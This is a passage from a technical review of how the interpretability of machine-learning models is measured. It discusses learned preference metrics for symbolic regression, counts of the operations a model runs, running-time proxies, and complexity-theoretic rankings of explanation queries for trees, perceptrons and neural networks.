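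The warm-up on the survey formula also gave every network the same starting point. Later simulations by Nadizar and colleagues suggest that this had a limited effect. In their version of the system, networks without a warm-up caught up with those that had one after about 20 to 25 answers, and the students in 2021 gave about 100 on average. The warm-up could still explain much of the agreement among students who gave few answers.

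The six inputs are probably the most serious limitation. Cubes, logarithms and maximums all count as non-arithmetic operations, so the networks can't learn that one student dislikes logarithms and another dislikes maximums. The footrule therefore measures disagreement only about what the six numbers capture. The comparison with the survey formula has a related weakness, since the 2020 survey didn't cover logarithms or maximums.

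### Whether students preferred their own formulas

At the end of each run, students saw formulas from their own run paired with formulas from earlier runs that had used the survey formula or size. The paired formulas had similar accuracy, and students didn't know which run each formula came from. Virgolin and colleagues took the formulas from each student's own run from the middle of the trade-off front and from a point closer to its accurate, complicated end.

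For the simpler formulas from the middle, the choice of metric guiding the search made little difference. For the more complicated ones, students favoured their own run over the one guided by the survey formula by almost 15% on the housing data and 10% on the credit data. They also favoured their own run over the one guided by size by 20% on the housing data, but on the credit data they favoured the size-guided run by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues explain this exception by noting that simple sums already predict credit approval fairly well. When the candidates contain no logarithms or cubes, there is little left to simplify except their length.

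They call the overall preference "only marginal", and even the largest lead is weak evidence. If each of the 49 housing runs supplied one comparison, a lead of 20 percentage points would be 29 or 30 choices to 19 or 20. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven roughly one time in five.

Using the personal metric also made the models slightly less accurate. In the middle of the front, their average test error on the housing data was 28.9, compared with 25.0 for the survey formula and 24.2 for size. On the credit data there was almost no difference.

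Even a clear win would not have shown that *personal* metrics help, because no student saw formulas made with another student's network. The networks agreed so closely that a classmate's might have worked just as well. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) includes this kind of control in a study of how to order the sentences in an explanation of a recommendation. Each of 122 participants first wrote about four situations, and a program identified which kinds of information, such as price or travel, that person emphasised. It then used this profile to order the six sentences of a new explanation, without changing the wording. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own profile, 66.0% when it followed another participant's, and 63.9% when it followed a profile pooled from everyone else.

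If that result holds up, it strongly supports personalising explanations. But a 20-point gain is surprisingly large for rearranging six sentences, so the result needs replication. It also concerns how to present information, and personalising a metric for choosing between formulas may not bring the same benefit.

### The 2024 re-examination

Nadizar and colleagues, who included three members of the 2021 team, tested the parts of the system separately to see which ones worked. They wanted it to handle models other than formulas, so they replaced the six hand-picked inputs with general descriptions of a formula's structure. The shortest description is the count of operations and variables mentioned earlier, which takes 24 numbers for the housing data. The next counts them separately at each level of the tree and takes 87 numbers, and the longest records what is at every position and takes 315.

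Nadizar and colleagues began with simulated users, whose true preferences are known. Some ranked formulas by size and some by the survey formula. Others gave each symbol a random penalty, which in the more elaborate versions also depended on the symbol's level or exact position. Each network received up to 150 answers, and they then measured how well it ranked 300 new formulas.

The shortest description generally worked best, although the differences were not statistically significant. It could not fully learn preferences that depended on position. The longest description could learn those better, but only after many answers. Showing users the most uncertain formulas, a central part of the 2021 design, was usually no better than picking pairs at random. In a longer test, it did better only after 200 to 400 answers, far more than most people would give.

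They then ran the whole system with simulated users who answered every five seconds. Different preferences led to formulas with different accuracy in most comparisons, so the choice of metric affects what a search finds. The quality of the trade-off fronts did not change significantly when users answered slowly at first and quickly later, when they did the reverse, or when the search used a fully trained network from the start. This makes it less likely that changes in the metric during the search caused the loss of accuracy in 2021.

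The results were less encouraging with real people, who on average preferred formulas made without their involvement to those from their own runs. The participants were 42 unpaid students in computer science and engineering at the University of Trieste, who used the system on the housing data and on a dataset about heating buildings. As in 2021, they then compared formulas from their own runs with similarly accurate ones made using size or the survey formula, without knowing which was which. This time they could also call a pair equal.

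Nadizar and colleagues attribute this mainly to having too few answers. The students gave barely 50 per run, about half as many as in 2021, and in the simulations, networks trained on fewer than 50 answers usually ranked formulas poorly. The networks also often failed to predict the students' next choice, an error that had been rare in 2021. Students who gave many answers tended to prefer their own formulas, but they chose how many to give and may have differed from the others in patience or care.

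The explanation is plausible, but the 2024 study changed several things at once. Its networks had 24 inputs for the housing data instead of six, and it used randomly chosen pairs. (Nadizar and colleagues say that the 2021 system used four features, but the 2021 paper lists six.) Testing the explanation would require an experiment that varied only the number of answers. For now, the two studies' results conflict, and the positive one found only a slight preference.

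### Getting more from each answer

Fifty answers may be enough with a better learning method. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), people repeatedly chose between explanations of a step in a puzzle. After 10 choices, they still preferred the standard explanations to the learned ones. After 30, they preferred explanations from a method called MACHOP in 70.7% of cases, compared with 44.8% for an older method given the same number of choices. The study used puzzle steps rather than formulas, but the gap suggests that the learning method matters as well as the number of answers.

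Another option is to get more information from each answer. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Regression from Multi-Format Human-Preference Feedbacks*, Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant present a system in which users can sort formulas into "best", "average" and "bad". If a user sorts ten formulas into groups of three, three and four, the system gets 33 ordered pairs, which would take 33 separate clicks in ML-PIE. Users can also mark both formulas in a pair as good, or neither, and can write a better formula themselves. However, the system is a demonstration, with no user study to support it.

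As a simpler improvement, Virgolin and colleagues suggest starting each new user with a network trained on other users' answers. Neither ML-PIE study tried this. It would probably help, because in the 2021 study the typical student's ranking was closer to another student's (a footrule of 0.13) than to that of the survey formula every network started from (0.20).

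## Counting the operations needed to run a model

Learned metrics depend on getting enough answers from people, but counting operations needs none. A researcher runs the model on an input and counts the arithmetic and Boolean operations that the computer executes. (A Boolean operation returns true or false, as when a program checks whether an income is above 30,000.)

There are good reasons to count operations. Counting takes little enough computation that researchers can apply it to thousands of candidate models. Two people who run the same counting program get the same number, whereas repeating the 2020 survey with new respondents would produce somewhat different weights. Counting also works for any model that a computer can run, so researchers can use it to compare models of different kinds. The runtime operation count is closely tied to simulatability, because it is roughly the number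 of calculations a person would have to do, in their head or with a calculator, to reach the model's output.

Slack and colleagues tested the count on 1,000 people and suggest that researchers could then use it to analyse other kinds of model without running a user study.

### How the counting works

Slack and colleagues worked with models from scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library for Python. For speed, scikit-learn does much of its arithmetic in code compiled from other languages, where Python's own tools can't track the individual operations. The researchers therefore rewrote the prediction code for decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks in pure Python.

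Python translates a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "multiply these two numbers". Its tracing feature can call a chosen function as the program runs, but normally only once per line of source code, which may contain several operations. Slack and colleagues changed the line numbers stored in the compiled files so that each instruction appeared to be on its own line. Their function then ran at every instruction and, if the instruction was an arithmetic or Boolean operation, added one to the total for that type.

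Their example is a decision tree with two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The input $a=-80$, $b=200$ ends at a leaf (an endpoint of the tree) at depth 5 and takes 17 operations, 6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean. The input $a=-64$, $b=115$ ends at depth 10 and takes 32, of which 11 are arithmetic and 21 Boolean. At each branching point, the program reads a value from memory, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. Slack and colleagues count the memory read as arithmetic and the other two as Boolean. For a leaf at depth $d$, both totals fit

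$$3d+2.$$

The two extra operations are presumably a final leaf check and a final memory read to fetch the answer. By this formula, the earlier loan tree takes 5 operations to refuse an applicant with an income of 20,000, and 11 to refuse the applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 12,000 and three years in the job. The number of operations a tree needs therefore depends on the input.

A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Slack and colleagues gave participants a worksheet that sets out the steps for a model with five inputs. If the total is $t$, participants calculate $1/(1+2.7^{-t})$, where 2.7 approximates the constant $e$, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5. Counting these steps by hand gives 15 operations:

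- five multiplications, one for each input;
- five additions, four to add up the products and one to add a constant;
- four operations for the logistic function (a change of sign, a power, an addition and a division);
- one comparison with 0.5.

The tracing program might report a different number for the same model, for example because it also counts memory reads.

A similar hand count gives 47 operations for a small neural network on another of their worksheets. The network has two inputs and two layers of three units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This takes five operations for each unit in the first layer and seven for each unit in the second, or 36 in total, and the final step takes 11 more. Logistic regressions and neural networks, unlike trees, take the same number of operations for every input.

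### Whether a comparison is as hard as a multiplication

The logistic regression has a slightly lower operation count (15) than the shallow leaf of the tree (17), but few readers would find it easier to simulate. To reach the leaf, a person makes five comparisons between an input and a number printed on the tree. The regression requires them to multiply numbers like −218 by 0.2 and then raise 2.7 to a power, and the worksheet includes a suggestion to type the expression into Google. Counting every operation equally assumes that a comparison takes a reader as much effort as a multiplication.

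The near tie also depends on what the researcher counts. The tree's 17 operations include six leaf checks and six memory reads, while the hand count for the regression leaves out reads. Counting reads of the five inputs, the five weights and the constant would bring the regression to 26. A person looking at a drawing of the tree sees immediately when they have reached a leaf, so the leaf checks take them almost no effort.

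| What the count includes | Leaf at depth 5 | Leaf at depth 10 | Logistic regression with five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf checks and reads for the tree, no reads for the regression | 17 | 32 | 15 |
| Leaf checks for the tree, reads for both | 17 | 32 | 26 |
| Reads for both, no leaf checks | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| No leaf checks or reads | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The deep leaf is harder than the regression by the counts in the first two rows and easier by those in the last two. All four ways of counting are reasonable, so a count means little unless the researcher says which operations it includes.

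Keeping the arithmetic and Boolean totals separate helps to some extent. The regression takes 14 arithmetic operations and one Boolean operation, while the tree's "arithmetic" consists only of memory reads, so a person following the tree does no sums. But ranking a model that needs more arithmetic against one that needs more comparisons still requires deciding how much weight to give each.

The count also depends on how someone writes the program. The logistic function gives more than 0.5 exactly when $t$ is above zero, so a reader who knows this can skip it and do 11 operations instead of 15. One of the five weights on the worksheet is 0, so the reader can skip another multiplication and addition and get the same answers in 9 operations. Functions such as cosines are even harder to count. Python normally computes a cosine in compiled code, so a tracer would record one function call and might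 not count it as an operation at all, although non-arithmetic operations lowered a formula's score the most in the 2020 survey.

Psychologists had dealt decades earlier with the problem that some operations take more effort than others. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, broke decision strategies into elementary steps, such as reading a value, adding, multiplying and comparing. They trained seven adults to choose between job candidates using six strategies. One strategy multiplies each of a candidate's scores by its importance and adds up the results. With four candidates and three scores each, it takes 24 reads, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons.

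The simplest model they considered adds up all the steps equally, which gives 47 here. Another gives each kind of step its own weight:

$$\text{effort}=\sum_k w_k n_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of steps of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the cost of one such step. Bettman and colleagues report that a weighted sum predicted both the time people took and the effort they reported well. The runtime operation count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

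The data on errors suggest some caution about giving comparisons a very low weight. One strategy required no arithmetic. People eliminated every candidate that fell below a cutoff on the most important criterion, then repeated this with the next criterion. They made more errors this way than with the strategy that required multiplication. Comparisons may be quick, but a long series of them leaves a lot to keep track of, so the best weights for predicting time may not be the best for predicting mistakes.

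Researchers could estimate weights for the operations in machine-learning models in the same way. The result would be a learned metric like the survey formula, and it would need respondents too.

### Measures of a whole model and of one prediction

Most research on interpretable models uses simpler counts, many of which describe the whole model, such as formula size or the number of nodes in a decision tree. Software engineers use a similar measure, cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. For the loan tree it is four, the same as the number of leaves.

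For linear models, the usual measure is the number of non-zero coefficients. Lipton connects simulatability to the common claim that sparse linear models, in which most coefficients are zero, are more interpretable than dense ones. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey, also describes parsimony as limiting the number of non-zero parameters.

Average path length instead describes a typical prediction, as the number of branching points a case passes through, averaged over a set of cases. Suppose ten people apply for a loan. Five are refused at the first branching point, on income, three are approved at the second, on debts, and two reach the third, which asks about their job. The average path length is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3)/10 = 1.7. A different group of applicants could give a different average for the same tree.

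Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, preferred average path length because it equals the number of true-or-false calculations in an average prediction. They worried that counting all the nodes could penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs complicated logic only for a few unusual ones. Average path length makes sense for a doctor checking an ordinary prediction, but a regulator who wants to know everything the model might do would still have to read the complicated branches.

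Wu and colleagues also applied the measure to neural networks and used it as a penalty during training. They fitted a decision tree to imitate the network's yes-or-no predictions and calculated the tree's average path length. A person who follows the tree isn't stepping through the network's own calculations, so the number describes the tree rather than the network.

| Measure | Kind of model | What it describes |
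|---|---|---|
| Formula size | Formulas | Whole model |
| Number of nodes or leaves | Decision trees | Whole model |
| Number of non-zero coefficients | Linear models | Whole model |
| Average path length | Decision trees | A typical prediction |
| Runtime operation count | Any model that a computer can run | One prediction |

The distinction matters a great deal for trees but makes little difference for linear models and formulas. Each non-zero coefficient in a linear model adds one multiplication and one addition to every prediction, and all of a formula's operations run every time.

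*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) turned trained neural networks into decision trees and pruned them, using the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned on average 90% of the original network's reward, and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. By the number of leaves, the second tree is 32 times simpler. But if both trees were perfectly balanced, the path to a leaf would shorten only from ten comparisons to five, and Slack and colleagues' count would fall from 32 to 17.

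Ringer and Tokic chose to count leaves partly because the count doesn't depend on how someone writes the code. They acknowledge that readers may find a larger tree easier to understand if its inputs are clearer, and they call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

Other researchers limit the model's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* restricts the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns scheduling rules as programs, allows a maximum depth of 4 because people find large programs hard to understand.

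### Running time as a measure

Several recent projects in reinforcement learning measure how long a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) takes to run, which is easier than counting its operations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used running time as a proxy for interpretability and reported averages of 79 microseconds for decision trees written as Python programs, 236 for scikit-learn decision trees and 466 for neural networks. The Python and scikit-learn trees each had 64 branching points, so the threefold difference between them probably reflects the software much more than anything a person reading the trees would notice.

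Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They did not use human evaluators because user studies are costly and there is no agreed definition of interpretability. They argue that researchers do agree that interpretability is related to simulatability, so they looked for a proxy for each of Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. They use the time a policy takes to choose one action to represent the work behind a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy. They argue that the number of nodes is not a sufficient measure because a single decision uses only some of them.

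Before anything is measured, each policy is "unfolded" into plain Python, with every calculation written out in sequence. For example, the original program for a linear policy that drives a car up a hill contains a single call to a prediction function. The unfolded version calculates three weighted sums, one for each possible action, and picks the action with the largest sum. Counted by hand, this takes 14 operations. Without unfolding, policies of the same type nearly always took about the same time to run, even when their sizes were very different, possibly because the library's own overhead took up most of the time.

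Kohler and colleagues trained roughly 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. They tested the measures on the simpler control tasks. Measured by running time, trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks. Measured by size in bytes, a network could score as more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. They think both results support their method, because the first agrees with earlier user studies that favoured trees and the second with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

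That is a lenient test, because they ran no user study of their own and any measure that scored every tree better than every network would also agree with the earlier studies. Running time also fails to reflect that some operations are harder for people than others. It weights each operation by the time a processor needs, and a processor multiplies −218 by 0.2 almost as quickly as it compares them.

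Unfolding has limits too. If a policy contains a loop whose length depends on the situation, its unfolded size changes from one step to the next. Kohler and colleagues also point out that a person supervising a policy might have to reread it at every step until the task ends. When they added up the running time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between interpretability and performance stayed the same.

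Direct counts are also still in use. One interpretability test in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) is whether a model can produce its output within a given number of operations. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) counts the conditions a program checks per decision in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. An earlier system, whose rules choose the submarine's individual moves, averaged 23.56 checks. The paper's own system averaged 3 in one version and 2.5 in another.

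The comparison is uneven, because in the new system the rules only choose between skills such as surfacing or fighting, and neural networks carry them out. Emunds and colleagues state that their count excludes the networks, and they leave a user study for future work. The rules alone determine the skill in the version with 3 checks, while in the version with 2.5 they may leave several skills open, and a trained network picks one. Emunds and colleagues consider the second version less interpretable, yet it gets the better score. If a count leaves out a system's neural parts, designers can improve the score by moving decisions into those parts.

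A large neural network needs so many operations per prediction that nobody can simulate it, and counting them would only confirm this. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead studies proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value, and estimates each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The researchers constructed such proofs for 151 transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and found that a better understanding of a network's internal mechanism made shorter proofs possible.

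## Ranking model classes by how hard they are to question

The runtime operation count measures the work behind a single prediction, but many questions about a model take more than one prediction to answer. The refused loan applicant may want to know the fewest changes that would get the loan approved. The loan tree has only three yes-or-no conditions, so anyone can try all eight combinations. A model with 60 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{60}$ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 36 years. Some kinds of model have a structure that lets a computer find the answer almost immediately, while others probably have no reliable shortcut.

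Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this difference to rank classes of models. They call one class more interpretable than another if a computer can answer explanation queries about it more easily. They judge ease by how fast the work grows as the models get larger, not by how long any one calculation takes.

### Classes of problem

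A problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the time grows with the square of the size, doubling the size makes the program take four times as long. A program that tries every combination of yes-or-no inputs takes twice as long for each input added.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" once someone proposes a solution. One example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list, say a hundred very large ones, add up to exactly a given target. Checking a proposed selection takes one sum, but nobody knows a fast method that finds a correct selection in every list that has one. Subset sum is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most researchers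 believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. All the rankings below depend on assumptions of this kind.

The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "no", usually from a counterexample. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many selections add up to the target. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?", where even checking a proposed choice may be hard. Researchers generally believe that $\Sigma_2^p$ contains harder problems than NP, and that #P is harder still.

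### Four questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues consider models that take yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. They study four explanation queries about a model and a particular input:

- *Minimum change*: can someone reverse the output by changing at most $k$ inputs?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: are there $k$ or fewer inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the others are?
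- *Check sufficient reason*: does a given set of inputs guarantee the output?
- *Count completions*: with some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest make the model answer yes?

The refused applicant has a high income, high debts and a short time in the job. The tree would approve the applicant after one change, either lower debts or a longer time in the job. High debts and a short time in the job are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the tree refuses everyone with both, whatever their income. Neither is sufficient alone, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. Income isn't one of them, even though the tree tests it first. Of the four possible applicants with a high income, the tree approves three.

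The formal definition compares two classes of models, $C_1$ and $C_2$, on one query $Q$. Class $C_1$ is strictly more interpretable than $C_2$ for $Q$ if answering $Q$ for models in $C_1$ is in a complexity class $K_1$, answering it for models in $C_2$ is at least as hard as every problem in a class $K_2$, and $K_1 \subsetneq K_2$. For example, $K_1$ could be P and $K_2$ could be NP. The definition gives a separate ranking for each query and no overall score.

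Barceló and colleagues applied it to three model classes. *Free binary decision diagrams* are like decision trees, but their branches can rejoin. No path tests the same input twice. A *perceptron* is a linear model that adds weighted inputs and a constant (the bias) and outputs yes if the total is at least zero. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary neural network.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
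|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams come out as more interpretable than networks on all four queries. Perceptrons do so on three and tie with networks on counting.

### Finding the smallest change

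A perceptron with weights 3, 2 and 1 and a bias of −3.5 outputs yes on the input (1, 1, 1), because the total, 3 + 2 + 1 − 3.5 = 2.5, is above zero. Changing the first input to 0 lowers the total to −0.5 and reverses the output, so the minimum change is one input. Changing only the second or only the third to 0 would leave the total above zero.

The same method works for any perceptron. Changing an input raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. A computer can therefore sort the inputs by how far changing each one would move the total towards the other side of zero, then change them one by one, starting with the largest effect, until the output reverses. No other selection of the same size could move the total further in that direction.

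For a decision tree, the computer works upwards from the leaves. At each branching point, it finds the fewest changes needed to reach a leaf with the opposite output, counting one change each time the route departs from the applicant's answers. In the loan tree, getting from the question about the job to approval takes one change. From the question about debts, approval takes one change on either branch, and the minimum at the top of the tree is also one. The computer visits each branching point once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

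Neither method works for multilayer networks, where the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues show how hard these networks are to question by turning a known hard problem, *vertex cover*, into a question about a network. An example of vertex cover is finding the fewest guards a museum needs so that every corridor between two rooms has a guard in at least one of them. Deciding whether $k$ guards are enough is NP-complete.

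A network can represent the museum. Each input states whether a room has a guard, and the network should answer yes only if every corridor has one. If the corridors join rooms A and B, B and C, and C and D, the condition is

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C) \text{ and } (C \text{ or } D).$$

Networks can calculate "and", "or" and "not" exactly, so a network can check whether a set of guards covers the museum. For example, a unit that adds up $n$ yes-or-no inputs, subtracts $n-1$ and replaces a negative result with zero gives 1 only when all the inputs are 1. With no guards, the network answers no. The fewest changes that would make it answer yes equal the fewest guards that cover the museum, which is two here (B and C, for instance). A fast method for finding the fewest changes in every network would therefore solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every other problem in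 NP. The query is no harder than NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed change.

### Trees and perceptrons trade places

Whether trees or perceptrons are more interpretable depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, and counting is easier for trees.

A sufficient reason in a tree must rule out every leaf with the opposite output. The loan tree has two leaves that approve. The applicant misses one because of high debts and the other because of a short time in the job, so the reason must include both inputs. In a large tree, there may be several inputs that could rule out each opposite leaf, and one input may rule out many leaves. Choosing the fewest inputs that rule out all of them is a hard problem, much like placing the guards. For a perceptron, sorting works again. In the example above, fixing the first two inputs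 guarantees a total of at least 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.5, so those two are a sufficient reason.

Counting is easy for trees because every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the computer can add up the number of inputs that reach each "yes" leaf. For the perceptron, it has to count the selections of weights that add up to at least 3.5. Three of the eight selections in the example do, but nobody knows a fast exact method that works for long lists of large weights.

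Barceló and colleagues also show that counting is easier for perceptrons than for networks, although it is #P-complete for both in general. If a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count efficiently by keeping a table of possible totals. Even with large weights, it can efficiently approximate the count to any desired accuracy. For networks, counting stays #P-complete with small weights, and under standard assumptions the count can't be efficiently approximated in this way.

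### Six layers against thirty-six

Many people also believe shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. Standard complexity classes can't show this, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used *parameterized complexity*, which treats a small number in the question separately from the size of the whole problem.

Vertex cover shows why the separation helps. A computer can decide whether $k$ guards are enough in time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the museum. For ten guards, $2^k$ is only 1,024, so the problem is manageable even for an enormous museum. Another NP-complete problem is deciding whether a network of acquaintances contains $k$ people who all know each other. Researchers believe no comparable method exists for this problem, so it stays hard in large networks even when $k$ is fairly small.

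The classes $W(\mathrm{Maj})[1]$, $W(\mathrm{Maj})[2]$ and so on form a ladder beyond the manageable problems, based on logical circuits of increasing depth. For networks with $3t+3$ layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change is at least as hard as level $t$ and no harder than level $3t+7$. The problem is therefore at level 10 or below for 6-layer networks ($t=1$) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks ($t=11$). This makes the 6-layer networks strictly more interpretable on this query, provided that each level is harder than the one below.

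Researchers have not proved that assumption. The theorem also covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units, and only the minimum change query. The result supports the common belief about depth, but it doesn't separate 6 layers from 12, or even from 33, so it is too coarse to help anyone choose between two realistic designs.

### Easy models that become hard to query

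Later research has found many cases in which a model reputed to be interpretable is hard to query. One problem with the 2020 queries is that they consider every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. The smallest change that alters a borrower's result might be to have no mortgage while still being behind on mortgage payments. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a second model that detects unrealistic inputs, and the explanation must ignore any input it rejects.

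If the detector is a neural network, explaining a tree or a perceptron becomes as hard as explaining a network. Minimum change goes from P to NP-complete for both, and the smallest sufficient reason becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. For example, if a classifier accepts only the present input, any change reverses its output. The only difficulty is then finding the nearest other input that the detector accepts, which is a problem about the network.

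Even a simple detector can make minimum change hard to compute. The problem is NP-complete when the classifier and the detector are both perceptrons. One can require a total of at least 1,000 and the other a total of at most 1,000, so together they require numbers that add up to exactly 1,000, which is the subset sum problem. Trees avoid this difficulty because a computer can efficiently merge a decision diagram and its detector into one decision diagram.

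The same difficulty appears in *ensembles*, which combine the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimum change is NP-complete for just two linear models. The proof relies on subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers are very large, so it is less worrying for two models whose weights have been rounded to a couple of digits.

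If the number of trees in an ensemble is fixed, a computer can answer most of the queries in polynomial time, essentially by going through combinations of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable, but ten such trees have $10^{20}$. Making the trees tiny doesn't help if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when explanations matter.

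*Generalized additive models* are perhaps the most surprising case, because people often choose them for their interpretability. They have the form

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1 f_1(x_1)+\dots+\beta_n f_n(x_n),$$

where each component $f_i$ depends on a single input, so a reader can look at a graph of each one. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study versions whose components are splines (smooth curves made of simple pieces), neural networks or groups of boosted trees.

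The sorting method for perceptrons still works if the computer can find the highest and lowest value of each component. For splines, it can do this with a formula. If an input has a handful of possible values, the computer can try them all, whatever the component is. But when an input can take any value in a range and the component is a neural network or a group of boosted trees, finding the highest value can be hard, and minimum change becomes NP-complete. Practitioners can avoid this by dividing inputs such as age into bands, as many already do.

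This hardness probably matters less to a person than to a computer that must guarantee its answer, because someone looking at a graph of $f_i$ can usually see roughly where it peaks. The hardness proof depends on components that could have a narrow, easily missed spike almost anywhere.

The table shows how these variations affect two of the queries.

| Model | Minimum change | Minimum sufficient reason |
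|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | P | NP-complete |
| One decision tree with a network as detector | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A fixed number of trees voting | P | NP-hard |
| One linear model | P | P |
| A few linear models voting | NP-complete (from two models) | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete (from five models) |
| Additive model with spline components | P | P |
| Additive model with network components, inputs with few values | P | P |
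| Additive model with network components, continuous inputs | NP-complete | coNP-hard |

A *decision set* is an unordered collection of if-then rules with a default answer. Each rule is usually easy to read, but Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) find in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees. Many of their proofs start from the question of whether a model gives every input the same answer. A computer can check this for a tree by looking at the leaves, but for a decision set it has to work out whether the rules together cover every possible case.

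### How far the ranking bears on interpretability

All these results describe the worst case. NP-completeness means that any fast method will probably fail on some trees or networks, but the ones people train may be much easier. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports experiments in which a simple greedy algorithm often found a smallest sufficient reason, even though the problem is NP-complete.

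Researchers can also use *SAT solvers*, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true and are often fast in practice. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), solving time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the smallest sufficient reason. Reasons that only had to hold with a certain probability were much slower to compute, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

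Two members of the 2020 team now accept a looser standard than polynomial time. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) present a language for writing explanation queries. They consider a query practical to answer if it takes a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, partly because tree-based models are often of moderate size. By that standard, finding the smallest sufficient reason in a tree is feasible, so perceptrons' advantage on this query matters much less.

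The ranking also applies to whole classes, so it can't compare two particular models. A tree with a million leaves belongs to the more interpretable class, and a network with two yes-or-no inputs belongs to the less interpretable one, even though anyone could list the network's four input combinations and answer every query by hand. For the same reason, the ranking can't guide training within a class. A symbolic regression program needs different scores for different formulas, but complexity classes give them all the same label.

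Small changes to the query can alter the ranking. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason in a tree is NP-complete, but finding one from which nothing can be removed is in P. This second task becomes NP-hard if the reason only has to make the output, say, 90% likely, because adding a true fact can make a reason weaker. If all combinations are equally likely, the loan tree refuses five of the eight possible applicants, but only one in four of those with a high income. Adding the refused applicant's high income to an empty reason therefore lowers the probability of refusal from 62.5% to 25%.

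*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this doesn't happen when the probability is averaged over all applicants. A computer can then find an irreducible reason for a tree's overall behaviour in polynomial time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) builds such differences into its definition of interpretability, so a model class can be more interpretable for single decisions or for overall behaviour, depending on the query. Even decision trees are easy to question only on some queries. Arenas and colleagues also prove that an earlier query language, FOIL, can express extremely hard questions about them, although it can't express the query for a smallest sufficient reason.

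The most basic objection is that the theory measures a computer's effort, not a person's. A perceptron with 10,000 weights is easy to query because a computer can sort 10,000 numbers in a moment, but no reader could step through its calculations. Once software has found the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the applicant can read it just as easily whether the model was a tree or a network. Complexity results are therefore better evidence about which explanations software can reliably supply than about which models people can understand. In their work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues similarly separate "computational interpretability" from human-centred understanding.

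Barceló and colleagues raise most of these objections themselves. They present their work as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about models, and don't claim to have found the right definition. They also say that a more robust notion couldn't depend on particular queries, which they leave as an open problem.

The ranking's agreement with common belief supports the measure less than it may seem. A computer can efficiently convert any tree or perceptron into an equivalent network, so a fast method for querying networks would also work for the simpler models. Networks could therefore never have ranked as more interpretable than trees on any of these queries. The real finding is that the gap is usually large. Even a perfect match with common belief would validate the measure only if the belief were correct, and showing that it is correct requires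 experiments with people.

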